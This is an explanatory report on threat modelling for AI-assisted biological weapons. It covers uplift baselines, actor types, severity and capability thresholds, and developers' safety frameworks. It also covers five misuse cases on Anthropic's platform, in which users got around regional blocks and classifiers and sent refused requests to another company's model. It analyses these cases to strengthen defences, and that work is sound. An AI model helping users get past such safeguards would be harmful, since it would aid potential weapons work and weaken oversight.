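# Threat modelling for biological misuse of AI: methods, the role of biologists, and adversary strategies nobody has foreseen

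## What is a threat model for biological misuse?

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause a harm, by what general route, with what help, and against what obstacles. Companies that build large AI models write threat models for several dangers, and biological weapons are among the most prominent. They worry that someone who wants to cause an outbreak could use an AI model as a tutor or research assistant and get further than they would have alone. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for taking the risk seriously. An infectious agent can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it, and advances elsewhere in biotechnology have already lowered some of the material barriers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers the danger low in probability and high in impact, and adds that its own staff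 disagree about how large it is.

### Where the method comes from

Threat modelling developed in computer security. The engineers of an online bank, for example, ask what they are protecting (customers' money and records), from whom (a thief or a dishonest employee), how an attack would generally happen (through stolen passwords, for instance) and which defences stand in the way (such as a second login code or a limit on transfers). They use the answers to decide where to focus their effort, so a bank that fears its own employees more than outside thieves will choose different defences.

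One early way to structure this reasoning was the attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. Adam Shostack, in *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, counts the attack trees in Edward Amoroso's 1994 textbook among the better-known early attempts. In *The threats to our products*, Microsoft engineers Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) urged every product team in the company to check its designs against STRIDE, a list of six types of threat, such as tampering with data.

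The STRIDE list changed who could do threat modelling. Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that his own smart-card paper from the same period only gave readers the conclusions of experts who had thought hard. With STRIDE, a team goes through a diagram of its own software and asks which of the six threats apply to each part. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, describes the resulting method as usable by non-experts. Fifteen practitioners later reduced threat modelling to four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*: what are we building, what could go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do that well enough?

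*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) explicitly applied the method to AI, focusing on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the actor, states the risk that exists without the model, lists the defences already in place, shows what risk the model adds, asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies that the paper checked had left steps incomplete. That did not make them wrong, but none of the six could show by itself that open models had added to the risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by Chinese researchers, uses a similar scheme that divides the problem into what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions.

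Threat modelling methods from software security do not fully fit biological misuse. A software team built the system it is analysing and can diagram all of it, whereas the biological "system" includes suppliers, laboratories, police and hospitals that no AI company built or controls. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that STRIDE and similar methods assume human attackers whose abilities stay fairly stable. These methods also offer no way to trace how a specific AI capability opens a particular route. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used incident records to help produce illustrative numbers for AI-assisted cybercrime, but found the evidence on biology too limited to support a numerical safety threshold.

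### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI model than with the other resources available. Those other resources are the baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine in advance whether a test will find uplift.

Suppose researchers set a harmless planning task and mark it out of 100. In this invented example, people with no tools average 10, people with a search engine average 40, people with last year's AI model average 55, and people with the new model average 60. The new model's uplift is 50 points over no tools, 20 points over a search engine and 5 points over the older model. Depending on which comparison they used, a journalist could truthfully report that the model makes people six times as good at the task or that it makes hardly any difference.

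The right comparison depends on the question. A company that wants to know how much danger a particular release adds should compare it with what people can already get, including older models. But if each release adds 5 points to the one before, eight releases take the average from 40 to 80 without any one of them looking alarming. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body of leading AI developers, calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem. Some developers avoid it by fixing the baseline at the tools of a particular year, but over time that baseline stops matching what an attacker would actually have. The Forum leaves the matter open. It seems sensible to report both figures, since one measures what the release adds and the other measures the total increase since the baseline year.

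The same difficulty arises when comparing an open model with a closed one, which users can reach only through the company's own service. The risk the open model adds depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* warns against assuming that they work well.

It also matters which kind of uplift researchers measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates knowledge-based uplift, meaning better answers and plans on paper, from "real uplift", which shows up in work at the bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes from the studies so far that AI helps mainly with digital tasks. Physical work remains a substantial barrier, partly because it requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can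 hardly pass on in writing.

### From uplift to harm

A gain in ability is not yet a gain in harm. Anterola and colleagues connect the two with a short formula for any one route of attack:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm caused by a successful attempt. The AI model's contribution is the value of this product with the model minus its value without the model. So a model can add harm by drawing in more people, by making them more likely to succeed, or by making successful attempts more harmful.

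P can be broken down into steps. The "biorisk chain" in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) has seven, from forming the intention to the release itself. An attacker has to get through every one, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an abstract chain has five stages, and the chance of passing is 90% at each of four stages but only 2% at the fifth. The chance of getting through all five is about 1.3%. Help that makes one of the easy stages certain raises it to 1.5%, while help that lifts the hard stage from 2% to 20% raises it to 13%. The hard stage is a bottleneck, the point at which most actors would fail and where help therefore matters most. A model could score very well on questions about the easy stages and add almost nothing to the danger.

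Not everyone thinks the difficulty lies in a single stage, and the same paper describes a disagreement about this over specialised biological tools. Peppin and colleagues hold that such a tool adds to real-world risk only if it changes the outcome of the chain by itself. Sandberg and Nelson calculated, on certain assumptions about how attackers' abilities vary, that making several steps a little easier also raises the chance of success. Both can be right about different chains. If each of the five stages had a 50% chance of success, the overall chance would be about 3%. Raising each stage to 60% would bring it to nearly 8%, even though no stage is a bottleneck. A developer who tests only the supposed bottleneck is therefore relying on the experts to have identified it correctly.

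### Two kinds of actor, two kinds of weapon

Most threat models in this field use two broad types of actor. A novice has basic technical training but no specialist knowledge of biological weapons. A well-resourced actor is a funded team or state programme with trained scientists. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often leaving even these assumptions unstated. Zhang recommends that they fix six attributes of the actor before testing starts: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This follows the practice in clinical trials, where researchers write down their analysis plan before they see any results.

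Threat models also distinguish known weapons, which use an existing agent that scientists have described, from novel weapons, which would use an agent with properties that no existing agent has. Combining the two kinds of actor with the two kinds of weapon gives four cases, and each raises a different empirical question.

| Case | What the developer has to find out | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
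| Novice, known weapon | Can people with basic training now do what they would otherwise fail at? | Trials of novices with and without the model, on harmless stand-in tasks |
| Novice, novel weapon | Can the model supply nearly all the expertise itself? | Tests of how much research the model completes without expert guidance |
| Well-resourced actor, known weapon | How much time and labour does a capable team save? | Comparisons of specialists working with and without the model; intelligence on state programmes |
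| Well-resourced actor, novel weapon | Does the model contribute ideas or designs that specialists lack? | Specialists' judgement of the model's scientific reasoning |

Results for one row do not carry over to another. If novices gain nothing from AI in a trial, that is little evidence about a state programme, whose scientists never needed the help the novices lacked. Chan and colleagues expect such programmes to gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest gain could matter more there. In the formula above, help for novices mostly changes N and P, while a novel weapon would change h.

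Evidence also gets harder to find towards the bottom of the table. Researchers can recruit dozens of novices and mark their work against a known answer. They have no known answer for a weapon that does not exist, and the governments that know most about state programmes keep much of that knowledge classified. This may be one reason why the Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that its members fully agreed only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled actors.

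### Language models and biological design tools

"AI" in this debate covers two kinds of software. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or genetic sequences, and produce predictions or new designs. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, introduced the term "biological design tools" and argued that the two kinds of software carry different risks. Language models could make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools could expand what the most capable actors can do, though using them takes skill. Together they might make these expanded capabilities available to more people, and Sandbrink called their interaction a crucial area to follow. He described these risks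 in 2023 as still largely speculative. Three years later, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a novel human pathogen that experiments then confirmed.

The distinction between the two has since become less clear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with other software) that now operate design tools on a user's behalf. A person who could not run such a tool can ask for its output in plain English. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that ESM3, a protein model, is itself versatile enough to count as general-purpose under European law.

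The distinction still matters for a threat model because the defences differ so much. A company that runs a language model as an online service can watch for misuse and close accounts. Many design tools are free to download, and nobody monitors how they are used on private computers. A survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. A threat model that covers only chatbots omits the risks from design tools.

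### What developers use a threat model for

Developers use a threat model to decide what to test, what to block and when to release.

What to test follows from the choice of actor and bottleneck, as the table suggests. Deciding what to block is harder, because much of biology is dual use, meaning the same knowledge can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Biologists knew about this problem long before AI. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) point to decades of work on which kinds of research carry both benefit and risk. They propose that AI evaluators concentrate on the few capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm such as a pandemic. A company that refused every question about viruses would mostly turn away students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Developers therefore use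 classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers, and rely on the threat model to define which kinds to block.

Much of this work is not public, because a detailed account of which kinds of help would matter most to an attacker is an information hazard, meaning true information that is risky to spread. Published threat models therefore tend to be vague on the points that outside critics would most like to check. For the same reason, and because weapons treaties and security laws limit what researchers may try, testers often measure help on harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones.

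Release decisions usually depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer defines in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its threat model included a person with basic scientific training who gets enough help from an AI to produce a weapon. Tests had not shown that Claude Opus 4 could provide that much help, but Anthropic could no longer confidently rule it out, so it released the model with classifiers and other protections as a precaution.

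## What is known about the people who might attempt it?

Anthropic's threat model for Claude Opus 4 involved a hypothetical person with basic scientific training. No public record describes such a person building a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Outsiders know about real adversaries only from a few historical cases, from government assessments and, since September 2026, from one AI company's account of what it found on its own platform.

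### Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and Biopreparat

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had advantages that few terrorists have. In the early 1990s it owned assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, ran its own laboratories and had members who had graduated from leading universities. It worked on biological weapons for about five years and tried several times to use them, but investigators never confirmed any casualties from those attempts. The group got further with chemical weapons, killing more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995.

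The biological effort failed partly because the group lacked expertise, since a science degree does not bring the practical experience the work demands. Bad management also contributed. Shoko Asahara, the group's leader, valued loyalty over competence and wanted quick results, and secrecy kept members from consulting specialists who could have corrected their mistakes. An AI model might have supplied some of the missing knowledge, but it is much less clear that it would have made up for the bad management.

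In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, so no court tested the case, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with decades of experience and legitimate access, and would have learned little from a chatbot.

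Biopreparat was far larger, employing tens of thousands of people. The Soviet government set it up in the early 1970s, soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and presented it as a civilian biotechnology organisation. Most of its researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which cites Ken Alibek, a deputy head who defected to the United States in 1992. Alibek described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. Western governments badly underestimated the programme until an earlier defector told them about it in 1989. The best-known deaths from the wider Soviet effort came in 1979, when an accident at a military site killed more than 60 people living or working nearby.

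Even so few cases can disprove simple assumptions. Aum's failure suggests that money and degrees are not enough, and the anthrax letters suggest that an attacker does not need an organisation. Biopreparat is the most troubling precedent for an AI company, because most of its scientists would have described their work honestly, and a company that judged users by their stated purpose would have found nothing wrong.

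The record is a much weaker guide to how likely an attack is. In the past fifty years, no group or individual acting without a state has killed more than a hundred people with a biological weapon. But if the chance of such an attack had been a constant 6% a year, fifty years without one would still occur about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). The record is therefore evidence against an attack every few years, but it is barely enough to distinguish an annual chance of 1 in 50 from one of 1 in 1,000, which imply a twentyfold difference in expected harm. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant, which people who worry about AI doubt.

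The known cases are also a biased sample. They came to light through a mass killing, a criminal investigation and a handful of defectors. People who gave up early left little trace, so nobody knows how many attempts there have been (N in the harm formula), or therefore what share of them succeed.

### What governments publish

Governments can intercept communications and question defectors, so they may know far more about state programmes than any company does, but they publish little of it. In its Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges that China, North Korea and Russia probably keep the ability to produce and use established biological agents and toxins, and that North Korea is still pursuing agents that cause contagious disease. Before the war that began in February 2026, Iran had not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes.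 In US intelligence writing, "probably" means a likelihood of about 55 to 80 percent, so the agencies are allowing for a substantial chance that they are wrong.

The agencies judge that most states with chemical or biological programmes have developed these weapons for limited uses such as targeted killings and special military operations, although some have recently maintained or expanded large-scale capabilities for the battlefield. Both kinds of use differ from the pandemic that AI developers mostly have in mind, so a threat model for a state programme would need its own assumptions about the harm a successful attempt would cause. It should probably also count accidents, since the agencies warn that advances in biotechnology could lead to unintentional releases.

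The agencies discuss AI in a separate chapter of the assessment, where they mention that it could help with weapons design in general, but they leave it out of their pages on weapons of mass destruction. Their terrorism chapter does not mention biological weapons. In it, they treat lone attackers inspired by foreign groups as the most likely threat inside the United States, and their examples are crude attacks, such as one with a vehicle. Little can be concluded from these omissions, because the public document deals mainly with the coming year and the agencies give policymakers more in classified form.

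The agencies also treat chemical and biological weapons as one category, but the attacks they cite are all chemical. They point to Russia's use of a nerve agent in assassination attempts and of chemicals against Ukrainian troops. Russia Matters' *US Intel on Russia* compares editions of the assessment and shows that the number of reported chemical attacks in Ukraine rose from "hundreds" in the 2025 edition to "thousands" in the 2026 edition. For biological weapons, the agencies judge capability and intention but cite no incidents that an outsider could check.

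In its 2025 report on treaty compliance, the State Department attributes a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons programme to North Korea, as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to the same edition, China's military was using AI in biological and toxin research with potential military applications. That is the most direct official link between AI and a suspected state programme, but it concerns a military's own use of AI and is not evidence that a commercial chatbot helped.

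Lists of suspects change over time. The State Department's chapter on the biological treaty (2025) covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Its report for 2002 and 2003, as described in Arms Control Today, also named Cuba and Syria. Those two countries may have ended their programmes, or the earlier judgement may have been wrong, and an outsider cannot tell which. Western agencies have erred in both directions. They underestimated Biopreparat for well over a decade. In 2002 US agencies stated that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme with mobile laboratories, but inspectors found neither after the invasion, and a key informant had invented the story.

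The treaty has no formal verification regime, so there is no neutral inspectorate to settle such questions. The reference article *Biological Weapons Convention* records one use of the treaty's complaint procedure, by Russia in 2022, over alleged weapons work in Ukraine. The article calls the allegation a debunked conspiracy theory. In June 2026 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which also issues the threat assessment, announced that it had found a secret network of 120 US-funded laboratories abroad, 40 of them in Ukraine. The biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026) accused the director, Tulsi Gabbard, of echoing Russian disinformation. A developer that bases its threat model on official assessments has to consider who was running the agencies when they wrote them.

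Some official assessments are also slow to appear. Sørensen notes in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that Denmark updated its national assessment of man-made biological threats in the summer of 2026. The previous update was in 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

### Five cases from Anthropic's platform

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, which historians and most governments cannot. In September 2026, Anthropic's threat intelligence team described five cases, which as far as Anthropic knew was the first time a company had published such evidence on biological weapons. The team chose notable cases and did not present them as typical. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. In at least four of the five cases, the work had a link to a state.

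| Type of work | Setting | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research that would enhance a mosquito-borne virus | Military research institute | Blocked the application; later editorial help on the research got through |
| Planning and analysis for research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible institution outside the US | Confined the work to two of the company's weakest models |
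| Grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | State-associated infectious disease laboratory | Did not block it |
| Catalogue of venom molecules, with software to design new ones | State-supported research programme | Let it proceed largely unimpeded |
| Computer redesign of toxins | National research programme | Let it proceed largely unimpeded |

Anthropic could not establish intent in any of these cases. The first two involved gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced property. Such work can reveal which natural mutations public health agencies should watch for, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The smallpox-related project aimed to weaken a virus, but knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability. The venom project openly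 sought medical treatments, including new painkillers, but some of the same molecules can paralyse.

In the first case, the company was concerned partly because the application presented the applicants as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The Biopreparat precedent makes this harder to determine, because if scientists can work on a weapons programme without knowing it, even a truthful answer from the user would not establish whether the research was meant for weapons.

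Claude's help varied widely. Anthropic describes its help with the bird flu work, over several weeks and thousands of messages, as mainly clerical assistance with study design and data analysis. But Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application on smallpox-related viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. These descriptions don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have produced without Claude. A trained virologist can write a grant application unaided, so Claude may have saved a few weeks of work or supplied a better idea than the applicant would have had alone.

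The research continued to advance after the virus-enhancement proposal was blocked and Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator of the service the scientists used to reach Claude was back within days, and refused requests went to another company's model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered. For threat modelling, this means that one developer's refusal may change where an actor gets help but not how much.

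### Why the classifier let some of the work through

The venom and toxin projects exposed a gap in what the safeguards covered. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from information about known weapons with catastrophic potential, and it appears to have done that. The scientists in these two cases, by contrast, were specialists designing new molecules, most of which had a plausible medical use. The grant application on smallpox-related viruses also passed, because it was dual-use and its stated focus was on weakening the virus.

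A stricter classifier would have blocked more of this work, but also much drug research. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably infer a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access, to users whose identity and institution it has verified.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder observes that Anthropic did not say how many were in the second group. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, blurred the distinction by applying the phrase "potentially concerning activity" to all 35. The figure is not a rate of misuse, because Anthropic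 did not publish how many researchers at these institutions use its models.

Anthropic interpreted the cases more cautiously than many of the headlines did. It believes they show substantial dual-use research, linked to states of concern, by people who routinely get around its access controls, but do not mean that a biological threat made worse by Claude is imminent. The company does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

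### What outsiders made of the cases

Anthropic had not shown that any of the five projects belonged to a weapons programme, but two former US officials who read the findings before publication drew stronger conclusions than the company did. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw in them real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

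Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks such a conclusion would be a leap. He told Gounder that these pathogens are present-day public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military affiliation is not suspicious in itself either, because the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that could endanger its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Little of this appears in a chat log, and weighing it requires people who can assess flagged activity as a specialist in the field would.

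The users' evasion of regional blocks is weak evidence that they work on weapons. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so every scientist who uses it there has to get round the block, whatever their purpose. If one in a hundred of these scientists works for a weapons programme, the chance that a scientist caught evading the block does so is still one in a hundred. An expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder anonymously that the cases fit legitimate researchers who want the help their American and European colleagues already have.

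Other signs carry more weight because a regional block does not easily explain them. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the toxin and the viral proteins vague in progress reports to the national programme. However, scientists also hide unpublished work from competitors.

A more basic objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can check its account. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable statements without asking meaningful questions, and mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are. Anthropic also had a financial interest in its reputation, since it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to the Associated Press story in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked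 misuse of its AI*.

This objection is fair, and it cannot be answered in public while the scientists' identities are protected. However, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier failed to stop three of five worrying projects and that a banned operator came back within days, which a firm that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would be unlikely to volunteer. Anthropic also says that it shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and the other AI developers affected, who could check at least some of them. The evidence is probably good enough to establish that trained scientists in blocked countries use Claude for dual-use research, but not that any of them was building a weapon.

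### The novice and the trained scientist

Early safeguards focused on less skilled people. Anthropic's 2025 threshold, for example, concerned those "with basic technical backgrounds", according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). The people in the five cases, by contrast, were working scientists, some with state funding and at least one group with access to a high-containment laboratory. Even so, respondents to a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts said the chief threat from AI was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states, as reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

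Part of the mismatch arises because Anthropic searched activity linked to state institutions, which will mostly turn up people who work at them. The company also chose to report its most notable cases, and it regards openly malicious requests as a sign of unsophisticated users, whom its safeguards would probably stop. A novice who asked a crude question, was refused and gave up would therefore not appear in the report.

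The historical record cannot settle the matter either, because it mostly predates capable models. The novice in a threat model is someone who would have failed without AI, or would never have tried, so such people should be missing from that record. Their absence is weak evidence that developers were wrong to plan for them. However, the five cases do suggest that planning only for novices was too narrow.

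Anthropic had already begun to widen its safeguards. In its tests, its 2025 models had fallen well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could no longer give that assurance for its newer models, and it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biology. These restrictions affect trained scientists far more than novices.

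## How do developers decide which actors and harms to plan for?

Anthropic widened its safeguards in 2026 because it could no longer rule out that its newer models would help trained scientists do harm. Most large developers now publish the assumptions behind such decisions in a safety framework, which lists the dangers a company tracks and the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. The reasoning in these frameworks follows roughly the same steps. A company chooses how severe a harm must be to count, names an actor, sets a baseline and divides the actor's effort into broad stages. It then looks for the bottleneck, sets a capability threshold, attaches safeguards to it and judges the remaining risk. Companies publish much more about thresholds and safeguards than about stages and bottlenecks.

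### How severe must the harm be?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms. It tracks a danger closely only if the danger meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model's ability to a severe harm.
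- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, with that actor or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

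Biological and chemical weapons are on the resulting list. Nuclear and radiological weapons are not, and OpenAI only commits to further research on them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, gives as one reason that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. A threat therefore seems to stay off the main list if testers cannot measure it, however severe it would be.

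OpenAI wrote the 2026 document to show how it complies with new rules in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the older framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it called the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents define the biological thresholds in almost the same words. If severity figures of 50 deaths and thousands of deaths lead to the same biological thresholds, the choice of figure probably has little practical effect in biology.

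Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts the harm from a novel weapon if its consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. For known weapons, it requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Neither threshold specifies a number of deaths. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that the company gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic because a chemical attack would probably have to consist of many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice. OpenAI has a similar priority and uses its biological tests to assess the risk from both biological and chemical weapons.

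These choices exclude some harms that governments consider likely. US intelligence agencies judge that most states with chemical or biological programmes want the weapons for limited uses, such as targeted killings. An assassination aided by a model would kill too few people to meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm or Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. The companies can reasonably concentrate on the cases that could kill the most people, but a rating of "low catastrophic risk" does not mean that the risk of misuse is low.

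### Who is the actor?

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of such a background. It describes the well-resourced team as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates of top international universities. Anthropic says it chose this description to match the teams that real attackers could put together.

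Zhang's six attributes of an actor (technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time) are a useful check on these definitions. OpenAI specifies only the novice's background. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's 2025 threshold for novices assumed that attackers had funding, full access to the model and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic's 2026 definition omits the funding and the time limit.

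The time limit matters because a tester has to decide what to simulate. Someone may make no progress in a weekend with a model that would help them substantially over a year. Anthropic partly fills the gap in its February report by assuming that a non-expert would need dozens of exchanges with the model over weeks or months. This assumption also determines which safeguard failures the company treats as urgent. A method of evading the classifiers is most worrying if it works reliably across many questions, because one that works only briefly or inconsistently would be of little use in a long project.

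Anthropic thinks that people with months to spend are far more likely to benefit from continuing assistance, but says it cannot be confident. A non-expert might obtain a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. The company says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if short sessions turned out to be enough.

The companies say less about how they chose these actors. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US Annual Threat Assessment to justify planning for states and other sophisticated actors. OpenAI draws on its own research and on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, approves each threat model. Neither company's framework includes an estimate of how many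 people fit each description or how many of them would try, although expected harm depends on the number of attempts.

### Which baseline?

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and its 2026 document keeps that baseline. Anthropic's baseline for its novel weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon and Meta compared their models with whatever was publicly available at the time of the test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 survey of its members.

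A model no better than the best of 2023 could therefore show a large uplift over the tools of 2021 and none over the models of 2023. Once one model has crossed a threshold set relative to the tools of 2021, every later model of equal ability will cross it too. The threshold is then still a reason to keep safeguards in place, but it no longer distinguishes a worrying release from an ordinary one.

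Anthropic's policy does not state a baseline for novices. Its older threshold compared the model with the online resources of 2023, whereas the February report refers to help "well beyond what's currently available on the public internet". The newer baseline changes over time, so the same model will appear to add less as the internet fills with AI-written material.

### Stages and the bottleneck

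The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers test whether a model could help an attacker at several points. Its list covers scientific reasoning about possible threats, acquiring materials and equipment, design, release, and research a model carries out by itself. Developers use similar broad headings. They generally do not publish which stage they believe would stop most people, because they treat it as an information hazard. Outsiders therefore cannot check that judgement, and much of the remaining analysis depends on it.

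The main exception is Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, whose definition includes the bottleneck. Anthropic regards scarce human expertise as the primary barrier to developing these weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic uses "small number" to mean something like hundreds of people.

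Anthropic set a threshold for the most serious category before it had a detailed account of the threat. Its version history (2026) shows that it added the threshold, which covers help to state programmes, in March 2025. In its February 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that it still had not developed detailed threat models of which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons. It revised the threshold that May to track "the threat model of concern" more closely. Setting a threshold early may still have been right, since waiting for a complete threat model would have left the company without one in the meantime.

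### Capability thresholds and outcome thresholds

Companies can define thresholds by capability or by outcome. A capability threshold specifies something the model can do, such as giving a novice expert-level guidance. An outcome-based threshold starts from an unacceptable event and describes a scenario in which a malicious user causes it. Testers then assess how much the model would help that user carry it out.

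The Frontier Model Forum describes a trade-off between thresholds based on capabilities and thresholds based on outcomes. Capabilities are easier to measure, but they are a less direct guide to harm, because a model may do well on a test while an attacker using it still gets stuck at a step the test doesn't cover. Outcome-based thresholds focus on the final harm, but it is difficult to write scenarios that are both realistic and complete, and a model that is safe in all of them could still be dangerous in one that developers missed.

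The Forum also describes two alternatives that developers rarely use for biology. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, which is simple to check but only loosely related to the model's knowledge of biology. A risk threshold sets a maximum for the likelihood and severity of harm. It would limit risk directly if the risk could be estimated reliably, but Anterola and colleagues found the biological evidence too limited for a numerical threshold.

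Meta is the Forum's main example of the outcome-based approach. It described a scenario in which small groups of people with low or moderate skills succeed at complex biological or chemical work, and graded its models by how much they would contribute to that success. This approach differs from the other frameworks only in degree, because OpenAI's definition of its lower threshold also refers to an outcome, the creation of a threat.

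The table compares the main definitions. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta follow the Forum's May 2025 list. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (definitions kept in 2026) | High: gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full process without human intervention | Tools of 2021 |
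| Anthropic, 2025 | CBRN-3: significantly assists people with a basic scientific background | CBRN-4: substantially improves what moderately resourced state programmes can do | Online resources of 2023 (for CBRN-3) |
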